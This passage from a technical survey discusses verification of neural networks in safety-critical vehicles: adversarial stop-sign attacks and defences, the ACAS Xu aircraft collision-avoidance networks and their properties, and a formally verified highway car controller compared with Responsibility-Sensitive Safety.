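The average share of frames in which an attack hides the stop sign poorly predicts whether the car will cross the stop line. At 25 mph, the original RP2 hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 71.2% of frames but never made the car cross the line. The new FTE hid it from YOLO v3 in 70.4% of frames and made the car cross in 40% of runs.

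The later system-level rate would also have failed to reflect the danger. The new FTE never hid the sign from YOLO v5 between 5 and 10 m. If we use six segments of 5 m, the factor for that segment is zero, so the rate is 0% for an attack that made the car cross the line in every run at 35 mph. The formula treats a detection at 8 m as enough, which may be true for lighting up a dashboard but not for stopping. To predict crossings, we should multiply only the rates for the segments before D.

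The simulator probably underestimates hiding attacks in another way. It deleted detections at random within each range, so long runs of misses were rare unless the deletion rate was very high. If stickers make a real detector miss many frames in a row, the tracker is more likely to lose the sign.

### Attacks and defences since late 2025

Newer results on production cars support the claim that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, drove two production models past printed images that weren't real signs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The team moved each car away after every run to clear its memory. The test again measured only what the cars displayed, and it covered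 only two cars and two types of sign.

The images for stop signs were less reliable in the dark, when the detector reported a stop sign in 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues write that sign memory can raise this to 100% at the system level, but the formula gives about 86% for three segments and 96% for five, and less if the segments depend on each other. Ma and colleagues didn't test fake stop signs on the production cars.

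In a simulator, the researchers' fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks never did, mainly because they worked only at close range and left the car too little time to react. One detection may be enough for the car to record a false sign, but the car can brake for it only if the detection comes early enough.

Some researchers now report both detection errors and how the car responds to them. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) studies pedestrians whose appearance makes a simulated car detect a stop sign. It counts false detections frame by frame, and separately counts an attack as successful only if the false sign makes the car stop completely.

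Other studies still test classifiers on photographs. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) report top success rates of 80% to 92% on four sign classifiers when they altered image files. For the physical test, they printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone and cropped the pictures. Lu and colleagues objected to the 2017 experiment because someone had already found the sign for the classifier, and the same objection applies here.

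*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar test of a defence. Four ordinary classifiers correctly read a real 35 mph sign with printed patches on it in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 with the defence added. The improvement is large, but the farthest photograph was taken from 4.58 m away, which a car at 30 mph covers in about a third of a second.

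Evaluations of defences come closer to testing the bad state when they include the car's movement. *RACF* (2026) measures how often a physical car stops for the sign, in ten trials per setting. The attack begins only after the car has detected the sign steadily, and lasts between half a second and three seconds while the car should be braking. A car with C2's kind of memory would already have recorded the sign, so this attack might not affect it.

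*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects a detector by generating varied copies of it while the car drives, so that an attacker can't know which networks a pattern has to fool. The paper reports that a simulated car could still stop safely at a stop sign with adversarial patches. On a small onboard computer, however, one detector processed 66.9 images per second, while ten generated copies together processed only 5.4. At 30 mph, a car would then travel about 2.5 m between images instead of 0.2 m. The paper therefore offers a faster mode that runs a single detector and switches on the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This mode works only if the car has detected the sign at least briefly, so it may not help against a pattern that hides the sign from the start.

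## Aircraft collision avoidance: the ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu networks are 45 small neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have been able to study them much more closely than the secret networks in production cars, because anyone can download them and their inputs are distances, angles and speeds instead of camera images. Researchers have studied their specification more than that of any other collision avoidance networks.

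### From a large table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tells the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) whether to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). The networks handle five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

The choice depends on seven inputs:

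- the distance between the two aircraft, in feet
- the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, where 0 is straight ahead and positive angles are to the left
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, where 0 means that both fly the same way
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which is 0 if they are already at the same height
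- the previous advisory

The designers used a probabilistic model of encounters to calculate the expected penalty for each advisory in millions of situations. They wanted to make collisions less likely without too many unnecessary alerts. They stored the penalties in a table, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest penalty.

The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is too much for many aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 MB as the memory of a recent flight management computer. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five inputs and returns a score for each of the five advisories,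 and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The 45 networks together need less than 3 MB.

### The ten properties

The networks only approximate the table, and they also return scores for situations between its entries. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties to check the networks against and built a tool, also called Reluplex, that searched for a counterexample to each one.

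| | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft straight ahead, coming closer head-on | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
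| 4 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | Intruder 250–400 ft away, ahead on the left, flying the opposite way | Strong right | Proved for 1 network |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 ft away, well off to one side or behind, flying the opposite way | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network |
| 7 | Vertical separation will last about 100 s | No strong turn | No answer |
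| 8 | As in 7, previous advisory weak left, intruder behind | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Counterexample |
| 9 | Previous advisory weak right, slow intruder 2,000–7,000 ft away, ahead on the right, flying the opposite way | Strong left | Proved for 1 network |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 ft away on the left, flying the opposite way | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network |

The counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory. If the ownship is already turning, they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error because the network's output differed from the table, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

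Property 1 has this form:

{ distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft, own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s, intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s } scores ← f(inputs) { score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500 }

The intruder is at least 10.6 miles away and flying at no more than about 41 mph, while the ownship is flying at 781 mph or more. The networks cover ownship speeds up to 1,200 ft/s, so even if the aircraft are flying straight at each other, they close at no more than 1,260 ft/s and have at least 44 seconds before they meet.

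A network can meet property 1 and still tell the ownship to turn. If "clear of conflict" scores 1,400 and weak left scores 1,300, the network satisfies the property but advises a left turn. It can also break the property while issuing the right advisory, as it does when "clear of conflict" scores 1,600 and every other advisory scores 1,700. Property 2 doesn't determine the choice either, because "clear of conflict" could have the second-worst score. Properties 6 and 10 do require the network to choose "clear of conflict", but in other situations.

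The ten properties are still a standard test for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes 186 tasks based on them. Properties 1 to 4 are checked on all 45 networks, and the others on one network each. Tools now get 116 seconds per task, whereas in 2017 Reluplex needed more than four and a half days in total to check property 1.

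### How Reluplex splits the problem into cases

Each network has 300 nodes that compute max(0, x), which means they either pass their input on or return 0. Once we fix which of these each node does, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and a standard method called simplex can decide whether a counterexample exists. But 300 nodes give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex therefore delays the choice. It looks for values that satisfy the linear equations, temporarily allowing a node's output to differ from max(0, x), and then corrects the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each behavior, only after correcting the same node five times. It also tracks the range of each node's input. If the input can only be positive, the node must pass it on, so no split is needed. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the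 nodes, the ranges determined the behavior of all the others.

The two-pixel network from the section on traffic signs shows why splitting helps. For ε = 0.2, the node h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) always passes its input on, so only h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5x₁) needs a split:

- If h₂ returns 0, then x₂ is at most 0.5x₁. The score for "limit" is 0.5, and the score for "stop", 2(x₁ − x₂), is at least x₁, which is never below 0.6. This case contains no counterexample.
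- If h₂ passes its input on, the score for "limit" is x₂ − 0.5x₁ + 0.5. The known counterexample, the image (0.6, 0.5), belongs to this case.

Interval arithmetic alone could show only that the two scores' ranges overlapped. After splitting the problem once, a tool can prove one half and find the counterexample in the other.

Reluplex rounds numbers during its calculations, as most programs do. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding error small but don't claim that this makes the proofs fully certain.

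### Why experts could write these properties

The condition "straight ahead and coming closer head-on" is easy to write for these aircraft networks, unlike "contains a stop sign". Property 3 expresses it as a direction to the intruder within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite. Each input is a physical quantity that people already use to describe danger, so the embedding gap, as Cordeiro and colleagues call it, is very small here.

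The preconditions can therefore cover whole ranges of situations, not just small regions around collected examples. Property 7, for instance, covers every distance, angle and speed for which its network was designed. The networks still depend on other equipment to measure these quantities, and a wrong distance can lead to a wrong advisory even if the network has all ten properties.

Katz and colleagues wrote the properties to check that the networks don't advise unnecessary turns, that they give consistent advisories within a region, and that they don't advise strong turns when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. None of the properties requires the two aircraft to stay apart. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with another to find out whether following the advisories avoids collisions.

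### Backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the networks in a closed loop, where each turn by the aircraft affects the networks' next inputs. They defined the bad state as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.

The assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight ahead at a constant speed. A real system would also have to cope with delays, sensor errors and intruders that turn, but it should at least be safe without them.

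Bak and Tran changed the system slightly by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its layers. They then divided all the bad states into 1,267,200 small sets and worked backwards from each.

For a set of bad states in which the ownship has just made a weak right turn, the computer can use the turn rate and the speeds to calculate exactly where both aircraft were a second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier states and keeps only the ones in which a network would have advised weak right. It repeats this second by second. If no earlier states are left, the aircraft can't reach that set of bad states. If the chain goes back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (11.5 miles), where the system isn't yet active, an encounter can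 begin normally and end in a near collision.

This is the reachable-set idea in reverse. It saves work because the method doesn't have to follow most encounters, which never come close to a bad state.

A route in the rounded system might not exist in the original one, so Bak and Tran replayed each suspicious encounter with the original networks and unrounded inputs. They usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute.

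| | Own speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late start | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still come within 309 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship turns into the path of an intruder coming from behind, and they come within 254 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when they lose vertical separation |
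| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory changes from weak left to strong right shortly before the near collision |

The tail chase is the most worrying case because the system caused the near collision. If neither aircraft had turned, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart, as calculated from the starting positions that Bak and Tran published. When the intruder was about 54,500 feet away, the network advised a weak right turn, and it kept the ownship turning right for the next 54 seconds.

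Developers often judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system in a large set of simulated encounters. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some near collisions that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

In the run with the slow intruder, the likely cause is how the network receives angles. An intruder directly behind the ownship has a direction of either −180 or +180 degrees. If it moves slightly across that line, the input jumps from one end of its range to the other, although the situation has hardly changed. Christensen and colleagues suspect the same problem in a simplified version of the system. They suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which don't jump.

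These near collisions are rare. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at the same height, an average of 17 in 1.5 million ended in one, and the average was only 0.07 when the aircraft were approaching each other vertically. In 150 million random encounters at the same height, the fastest ownship in a near collision was flying at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a case at 882 ft/s, so random testing would probably have missed the more unusual cases.

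Bak and Tran also proved safety under narrower conditions. If the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, no encounter in the rounded system ends in a near collision. The proof took 32 minutes, but it doesn't cover the original, unrounded system. It also checks the distance only once a second, so it could miss a closer approach in between.

All these results concern the early prototype networks. They don't show that an aircraft in service would behave in the same way.

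### Why the ten properties didn't exclude these encounters

None of the ten properties covers any situation that arises in the first three runs in the table. For example, property 3 applies only if the ownship is flying at 980 ft/s or more, and in the tail chase its speed was 114 ft/s. The network could therefore satisfy all ten properties and still cause this near collision.

Most of the preconditions are also very narrow. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the input space, calculated by multiplying the shares of each input's range that it covers. Many of the uncovered situations are harmless, but the dangerous ones aren't all close to the ownship. The tail chase went wrong when the intruder was still more than ten miles away.

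Even where the properties apply, they do little to prevent the bad state. Under property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet within 0.93 seconds. The property requires a turn, but even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same height, a near collision is already unavoidable. For 32 of the 42 networks tested, vertical separation will last about five seconds or more. By then the aircraft will have passed each other and be thousands of feet apart, so the turn is usually unnecessary.

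Property 5 is a clearer example. It requires a strong right turn when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and there is no vertical separation. All of these situations are already bad states by Bak and Tran's definition, so a system that always avoided near collisions would never need property 5.

Property 4 can make more of a difference because the intruder is flying the same way as the ownship, which leaves 2 to 6.5 seconds before the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. In 6.5 seconds, a strong turn moves the ownship more than 1,000 feet sideways. But the property only rules out "clear of conflict", so the network can still advise a weak turn or a turn in either direction.

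The properties are still useful as checks on training. A network that returned "clear of conflict" with an intruder 1,500 feet straight ahead would clearly be a poor copy of the table. But no proof connects the properties to a safe distance between aircraft, whereas Daggitt and colleagues' proof connected the network's output to the car staying on the road in the wind.

Adding a property that forbids the turn in the tail chase would fix that encounter, but the same turn may be right in a slightly different one. To find all the turns that should be forbidden, engineers have to calculate where the aircraft go next, as Bak and Tran did.

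### Repairing the networks

When a tool finds a counterexample, developers can retrain the network. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) automates this. It searches for inputs that badly violate a property, continues the training with a penalty for those inputs, and repeats both steps until it finds no more such inputs. A verification tool then checks the result.

The repair method succeeded in 28 of 36 cases. The repaired networks chose the same advisory as the originals in a median of 99.5% of sampled situations. A competing method repaired 29 cases, but its median agreement with the originals was only 87.6%.

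However, all 28 successes were for property 2, whose violations Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable. The program produced no proven repair for property 7, for a combination of five properties on one network, or for property 8, where Katz and colleagues had found a real disagreement with the table.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also had no access to the original training data, so they compared each repaired network with the old network instead of with the table. If the old network was wrong about a turn, they counted the same mistake in a repaired network as correct. They didn't test whether the repaired networks kept aircraft apart.

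### Matching the table exactly

Recent work aims instead to guarantee that the compressed system gives the same advisory as the original table. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often five of the 45 networks match the table. The networks agreed with it in 92% to 99% of situations where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it is a turn.

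An average over all situations would hide this, because "clear of conflict" is by far the most common advisory. But not every disagreement is dangerous, and advising weak right instead of strong right counts as an error just as advising a left turn does.

Boniol and colleagues then compressed the tables without a network. They encoded each situation as 30 yes-or-no values and built a diagram that checks these values one at a time until it reaches an advisory. Large regions of the table contain the same advisory, so many branches are identical, and the diagram stores each of these only once. Each previous advisory has its own table of nearly 90 million situations. The diagrams reduce each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and return the same advisory as the table in every situation.

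The diagrams are larger than the nine networks for one previous advisory, which take up about 0.5 MB, but they are still small enough for an aircraft computer. They were also faster on average on a desktop computer. The main reason for using networks here was to save memory, and these results make that reason much weaker. However, the diagrams keep only the chosen advisory, not the scores that ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders, so they can't yet replace the table in such encounters.

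Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the diagrams, which amounts to checking the tables themselves. They report that several properties fail there, and ask whether the table or the properties should count as correct. The conflict is smaller than this suggests, because Katz and colleagues stated properties 5 and 7 only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and the table satisfies both in that case. Property 5 fails only if the previous advisory was weak right or strong right, and property 7 only if it was weak left or weak right. Properties 1 and 2 fail too, but they are about scores, which the diagrams don't contain, and Boniol and colleagues don't explain how they checked them.

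Property 8 holds on the table, which fits the earlier finding that the network's violation was a copying error.

Christensen and colleagues keep the networks but add a second table that lists their mistakes, a combination they call a Safety Net. To build it, they run each network on every situation in the original table and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. During flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The system gives correct advisories even with a badly trained network, because a worse network only makes the list longer.

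They tested this on two simplified public systems, not on the 45 networks. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

| System | Situations the networks get right | Size of networks | Size of list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

For HCAS, the list contains roughly 7,500 of 2.15 million situations. The VCAS list is much longer because its table has about 36 million situations. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the total size to about 20 MiB, but they warn that a system with the full range of speeds and distances would need far more space than either.

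The guarantee holds only for situations in the table. If a situation falls between entries, the system rounds to the nearest one. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 covered continuous regions between entries, but only for aircraft at the same height, each flying at one fixed speed.

HCAS also assumes both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, so it leaves out the large differences in speed that led to most of Bak and Tran's counterexamples. With almost the same fixed speeds, 200 and 185 ft/s, Bak and Tran proved in about a minute that the rounded version of the 45 networks avoids near collisions.

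A network that agrees with the table keeps aircraft apart only if the table's own advisories do. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so their results don't show whether the table would have avoided the tail chase. The diagrams and the Safety Nets both round each situation to a fixed grid, so engineers could in principle adapt the backward search to check both for near collisions, though neither team reports having done so.

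## A highway car with a neural-network controller

Bak and Tran found the dangerous aircraft encounters by having a computer search backwards from near collisions. For two cars in one lane, a short formula describes the states from which a crash is still avoidable, and a controller can check it before every action. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved such a formula correct for the ABZ'25 case study, a shared problem for formal methods researchers. In the case study, a neural network decides whether a highway car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates.

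### Out of contact but unable to stop

The model contains one straight lane, the car with the network ("our car") and one other car. Neither car reverses or changes lanes. The bad state is an overlap, meaning the two cars' positions are less than one car length apart.

A rule that forbids only the bad state is too weak here, as it was for the invented car at the stop sign. Suppose our car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), 50 m behind a stationary car, and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 m to stop, so even if it brakes at once, it hits the other car two seconds later at 20 m/s (45 mph).

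The requirement therefore has to keep the car within a smaller set of states. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a control invariant set as one that contains no bad states and in which the car always has an action that keeps it in the set. A car that starts in such a set and always takes such an action never reaches a bad state.

### The gap needed to react and brake

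Write v for the speed of our car, u for the speed of the car in front, and g for the gap between their bumpers. Our car can always brake at a rate of at least b. The car in front may brake at any rate up to B. If both cars brake until they stop, our car travels at most v²/(2b) and the other at least u²/(2B). They stay apart if

g > v² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

The gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so only those two moments need checking. If we assume b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², and both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the starting gap must be more than 90 − 56 = 34 m.

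That is enough only if our car brakes immediately. The controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds, so if it chooses an acceleration a, the car may continue at that acceleration for T seconds before it can start to brake. By then it has travelled vT + aT²/2 and its speed is v + aT. The gap must therefore satisfy

g > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Prebet and colleagues use a separate condition for a car that will come to a stop within the T seconds. With T = 1 s and our car travelling at 30 m/s, these are the smallest gaps at which each action is safe:

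| Speed of the car in front | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 34 m | 64 m | 99 m |
| 20 m/s | 65 m | 95 m | 130 m |
| 0 m/s | 90 m | 120 m | 155 m |

For example, if our car is 80 m behind a car travelling at the same speed, it may keep its speed but not accelerate.

### Every controller, for trips of any length

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix computing steps with physical motion. An engineer can write "choose any acceleration within these limits" as one step and a differential equation for the car's movement as the next. Prebet and colleagues describe the highway as a loop. The other car chooses any acceleration it is capable of, our car chooses one that passes the check, and both cars move for up to T seconds. The theorem has the form

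assumptions → [loop] no overlap

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs in this logic, took less than a minute to check the case in which our car is behind.

The argument is by induction. Suppose braking is still enough to avoid a crash. If the controller's choice satisfies the second formula, braking will still be enough at the next decision, at most T seconds later. If it doesn't, our car brakes instead, at b or harder. While it brakes, the point where it will stop doesn't move forward, and the earliest point where the other car could stop doesn't move back, whatever that car does. So braking is still enough at every later decision. The theorem assumes that braking is enough at the start, since otherwise no controller could guarantee safety.

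The proof covers every controller that respects the condition, including a neural network, because it doesn't depend on how the controller makes its choice. The time between decisions can vary up to T, and the braking force can vary above b. The proof also holds for trips of any length, unlike most step-by-step calculations of a reachable set.

### Specification, monitor or filter

Prebet and colleagues turn the condition into a specification for the network:

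{ braking is still enough } action ← f(positions, speeds) { the gap is large enough for that action }

This is a network-level property, and the theorem shows that it implies the system-level one. The ten ACAS Xu properties had no such link to a system-level property. When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the specification requires the network to brake at a gap of 50 m, forbids it to accelerate at 80 m, and does not restrict it at 100 m. Most verification tools can't check this specification because it contains squares of speeds, so the team used its own tool, NCubeV.

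The condition can also serve as a runtime monitor, which checks each action and replaces an unsafe one with braking. Suppose that at a gap of 80 m, accelerating is unsafe but keeping speed is safe, and the network scores "accelerate" highest and "keep speed" second. The monitor would make the car brake, whereas a filter (which the team calls a shield) would choose "keep speed", the safe action with the highest score. Neither method requires inspecting the network, and a verified network could drive without them, but both need a safe action to fall back on.

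Other teams use similar filters. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a system that lets an unverified program drive while the gap is safe, hands control to a simple, proven controller when it isn't, and switches back once there is enough room. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) applies the idea to a network that issues driving commands directly. For several kinds of hazard, its filter limits the commanded speed to √(2 × braking rate × distance), the highest speed from which the car can still stop in time. If the hazard is 40 m away and the car brakes at 5 m/s², the limit is 20 m/s.

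### A brake command that speeds the car up

When Prebet and colleagues tried to apply the proof to the networks supplied with the case study, they found that the simulator didn't match the written specification. The specification said that "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, as configured for these networks, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" changed the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up. The proof doesn't apply to such a car, so the team trained a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

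The simulator also always gave our car its strongest braking, while the specification allows weaker braking. The other cars followed a model developed to study traffic jams, and rarely braked hard. Some cars also reached speeds outside the permitted range. The filter should normally act only while the surroundings behave as the proof assumes, but that rule would have switched it off in most situations, so the team relaxed the rule and checked only whether braking was still enough.

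### What the verifier found

NCubeV ran for 3.6 hours on the first network and found 14,917 regions of inputs that break the specification. The team started simulations from these regions and found 538 crashes with the simulator's usual traffic, all of which the network-controlled car could have avoided by braking. They found 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop.

A counterexample doesn't always lead to a crash, because the specification has to allow for the car in front braking as hard as it can. A network that keeps the car at the same speed when the gap is 50 m violates the specification, but the cars don't collide if the one in front keeps driving.

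The team also ran 1,000 simulations in which the front car made an emergency stop and the following car had only its weaker braking. Every run started in a state from which braking could prevent a crash. The following car crashed in 99.6% of runs with the network alone, and in none with the monitor or the filter. Hard braking by other cars was rare in the network's training, so it hadn't learned to leave enough room.

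The team trained a second network with frequent emergency stops. In each round of decisions, there was a 15% chance that a car would begin one. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car, but NCubeV found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. These led to 4,852 simulated crashes in usual traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car.

These totals show how little 1,000 successful runs can prove. If crashes occurred at random in 0.1% of such runs, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs. The totals don't measure how often the second network would crash, because the verifier searches for failures. They also don't show that it was worse than the first, because the team checked it with up to five cars and the first with only two.

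In 221 of the simulations for the second network, there was a crash even when our car made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. These crashes came from numerical error, because the simulator moves cars in short time steps. For example, if a car moves at its old speed for each tenth of a second and only then slows down, it needs 91.5 m instead of 90 m to stop from 30 m/s at 5 m/s². With shorter time steps, these false crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

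Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe networks. They generally treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but note that in other projects the error could be in the model used for the proof.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known safe-distance rule for automated cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is older than this proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) to express the legal duty of reasonable care mathematically. They didn't want to rely on test mileage alone, because showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and developers would have to start again after every software change.

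RSS doesn't promise that a car will never be in a crash, since other drivers may still hit it. The aim is that the car never causes a crash, and that there would be no crashes at all if everyone followed the rules. The first of its five rules is not to hit someone from behind. The minimum distance for this is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B), or 0 if the result is negative

Here ρ is the response time, and a is the highest acceleration the rear car might use during that time. If the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

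This is the same formula as before, except that RSS always uses the highest acceleration, while Prebet and colleagues use the one the controller has chosen. With the values in the table, RSS requires a gap of 99 m behind a car travelling at the same speed. At 80 m, our car would have to brake under RSS, but the newer condition lets it keep its speed. The RSS distance depends heavily on the assumed values, and falls to 55 m with a response time of 0.5 s and a highest acceleration of 2 m/s². *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a United Nations regulation that uses a similar formula, but with comfortable braking for the rear car and a fixed extra distance.

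Some cruise-control systems use a simpler rule that ignores the speed of the car in front. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, trained networks to imitate one such system, which keeps a minimum time gap plus a fixed margin. With a gap of 1.5 s and a margin of 5 m, the minimum distance at 30 m/s is 50 m. Under our assumptions, that is enough to brake behind a car travelling at the same speed, but 40 m too short behind a stationary one.

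### The other car's brakes, and other objections to RSS

Both RSS and the newer proof assume that the front car never brakes harder than B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and ours is 35 m behind, which is just enough for B = 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 45 m. Our car then has 80 m to stop but needs 90 m, so it hits the front car at 10 m/s (22 mph). The front car would lose speed even faster if it ran into a stopped lorry.

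Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. A higher B covers more cases but requires longer gaps. With B = 10 m/s², the 99 m gap becomes 110 m, and with no limit it becomes 155 m, as if every car ahead were already stationary. They think regulators should set B because it determines what drivers may assume about each other.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) raises the broader objection that road and vehicle conditions vary too much for any single set of values to work. If our car is on a slippery patch where it can brake at only 3 m/s², while the car in front has good grip, the gap needed for immediate braking rises from 34 m to 94 m. A car that always allowed for this would drive far too cautiously.

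Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest using different values for wet or icy roads. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the assumed braking to the reported road surface and adds distance when visibility is poor. These adjustments make the rule more practical, but the guarantee then also depends on the car judging the road surface correctly.

Another complaint, in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), was that nobody had written the RSS rules in a formal logic, so nobody could prove what followed from them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since formalized the rules for driving along a lane and used KeYmaera X to prove that cars following them don't collide.

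Under RSS, a driver who departs from the proper response is responsible for a resulting collision. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that the departure may have helped other road users. This is a reason to be cautious about using RSS to assign fault, but it doesn't affect the calculation of the safe gap.

RSS works better than the newer proof when our car has one car close in front and another close behind. The proof considers only one other car at a time. If a car approaching from behind gets too close, our car accelerates away, but with another car close in front, it would have to brake and accelerate at once. In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid such contradictions by making only the rear car responsible for the gap.

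### When the measured gap is wrong

The proof assumes that the controller receives accurate positions and speeds for both cars. A real car gets these values from sensors and often from perception networks, and a modest error can eliminate the safety margin. If the car in front is travelling at 25 m/s but the network estimates 30 m/s, the controller will act as if 34 m were enough to brake, when the car needs 51 m.

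Researchers use perception contracts to state how large such errors may be. As Miao and colleagues define it, a contract lists, for each true state, all the readings that the perception system may return. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the system's actual readings are always on the list, in all the weather and light that the contract covers.
- Correctness: whichever listed reading the controller receives, its action keeps the car in the control invariant set.

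Suppose the contract allows an error of up to 10 m in the measured gap, and both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. At a true gap of 60 m, the reading may be 70 m. A controller that keeps its speed whenever the reading is above 64 m would then keep its speed when it should brake, which breaks the correctness condition. If the controller keeps its speed only when the reading is above 74 m, the condition holds for this choice. With an error of 11 m, the guarantee fails again.

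The permitted error can depend on the situation. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that a small racing car made most of its perception errors near a corner, so a single limit for the whole track would be too loose on the straights. *Safety-Filtered Distributed Koopman-MPC* (2026), which is about robots, subtracts the largest possible measurement errors from the measured distances before deciding whether an action is safe. If no action is judged safe, the paper makes no claim about safety until the next decision.

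Miao and colleagues use a contract in reverse while the car is driving. Their method computes which true states could have produced a reading, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. If the reading is 60 m and the true gap could be anywhere from 50 to 70 m, the controller acts as if the gap were 50 m.

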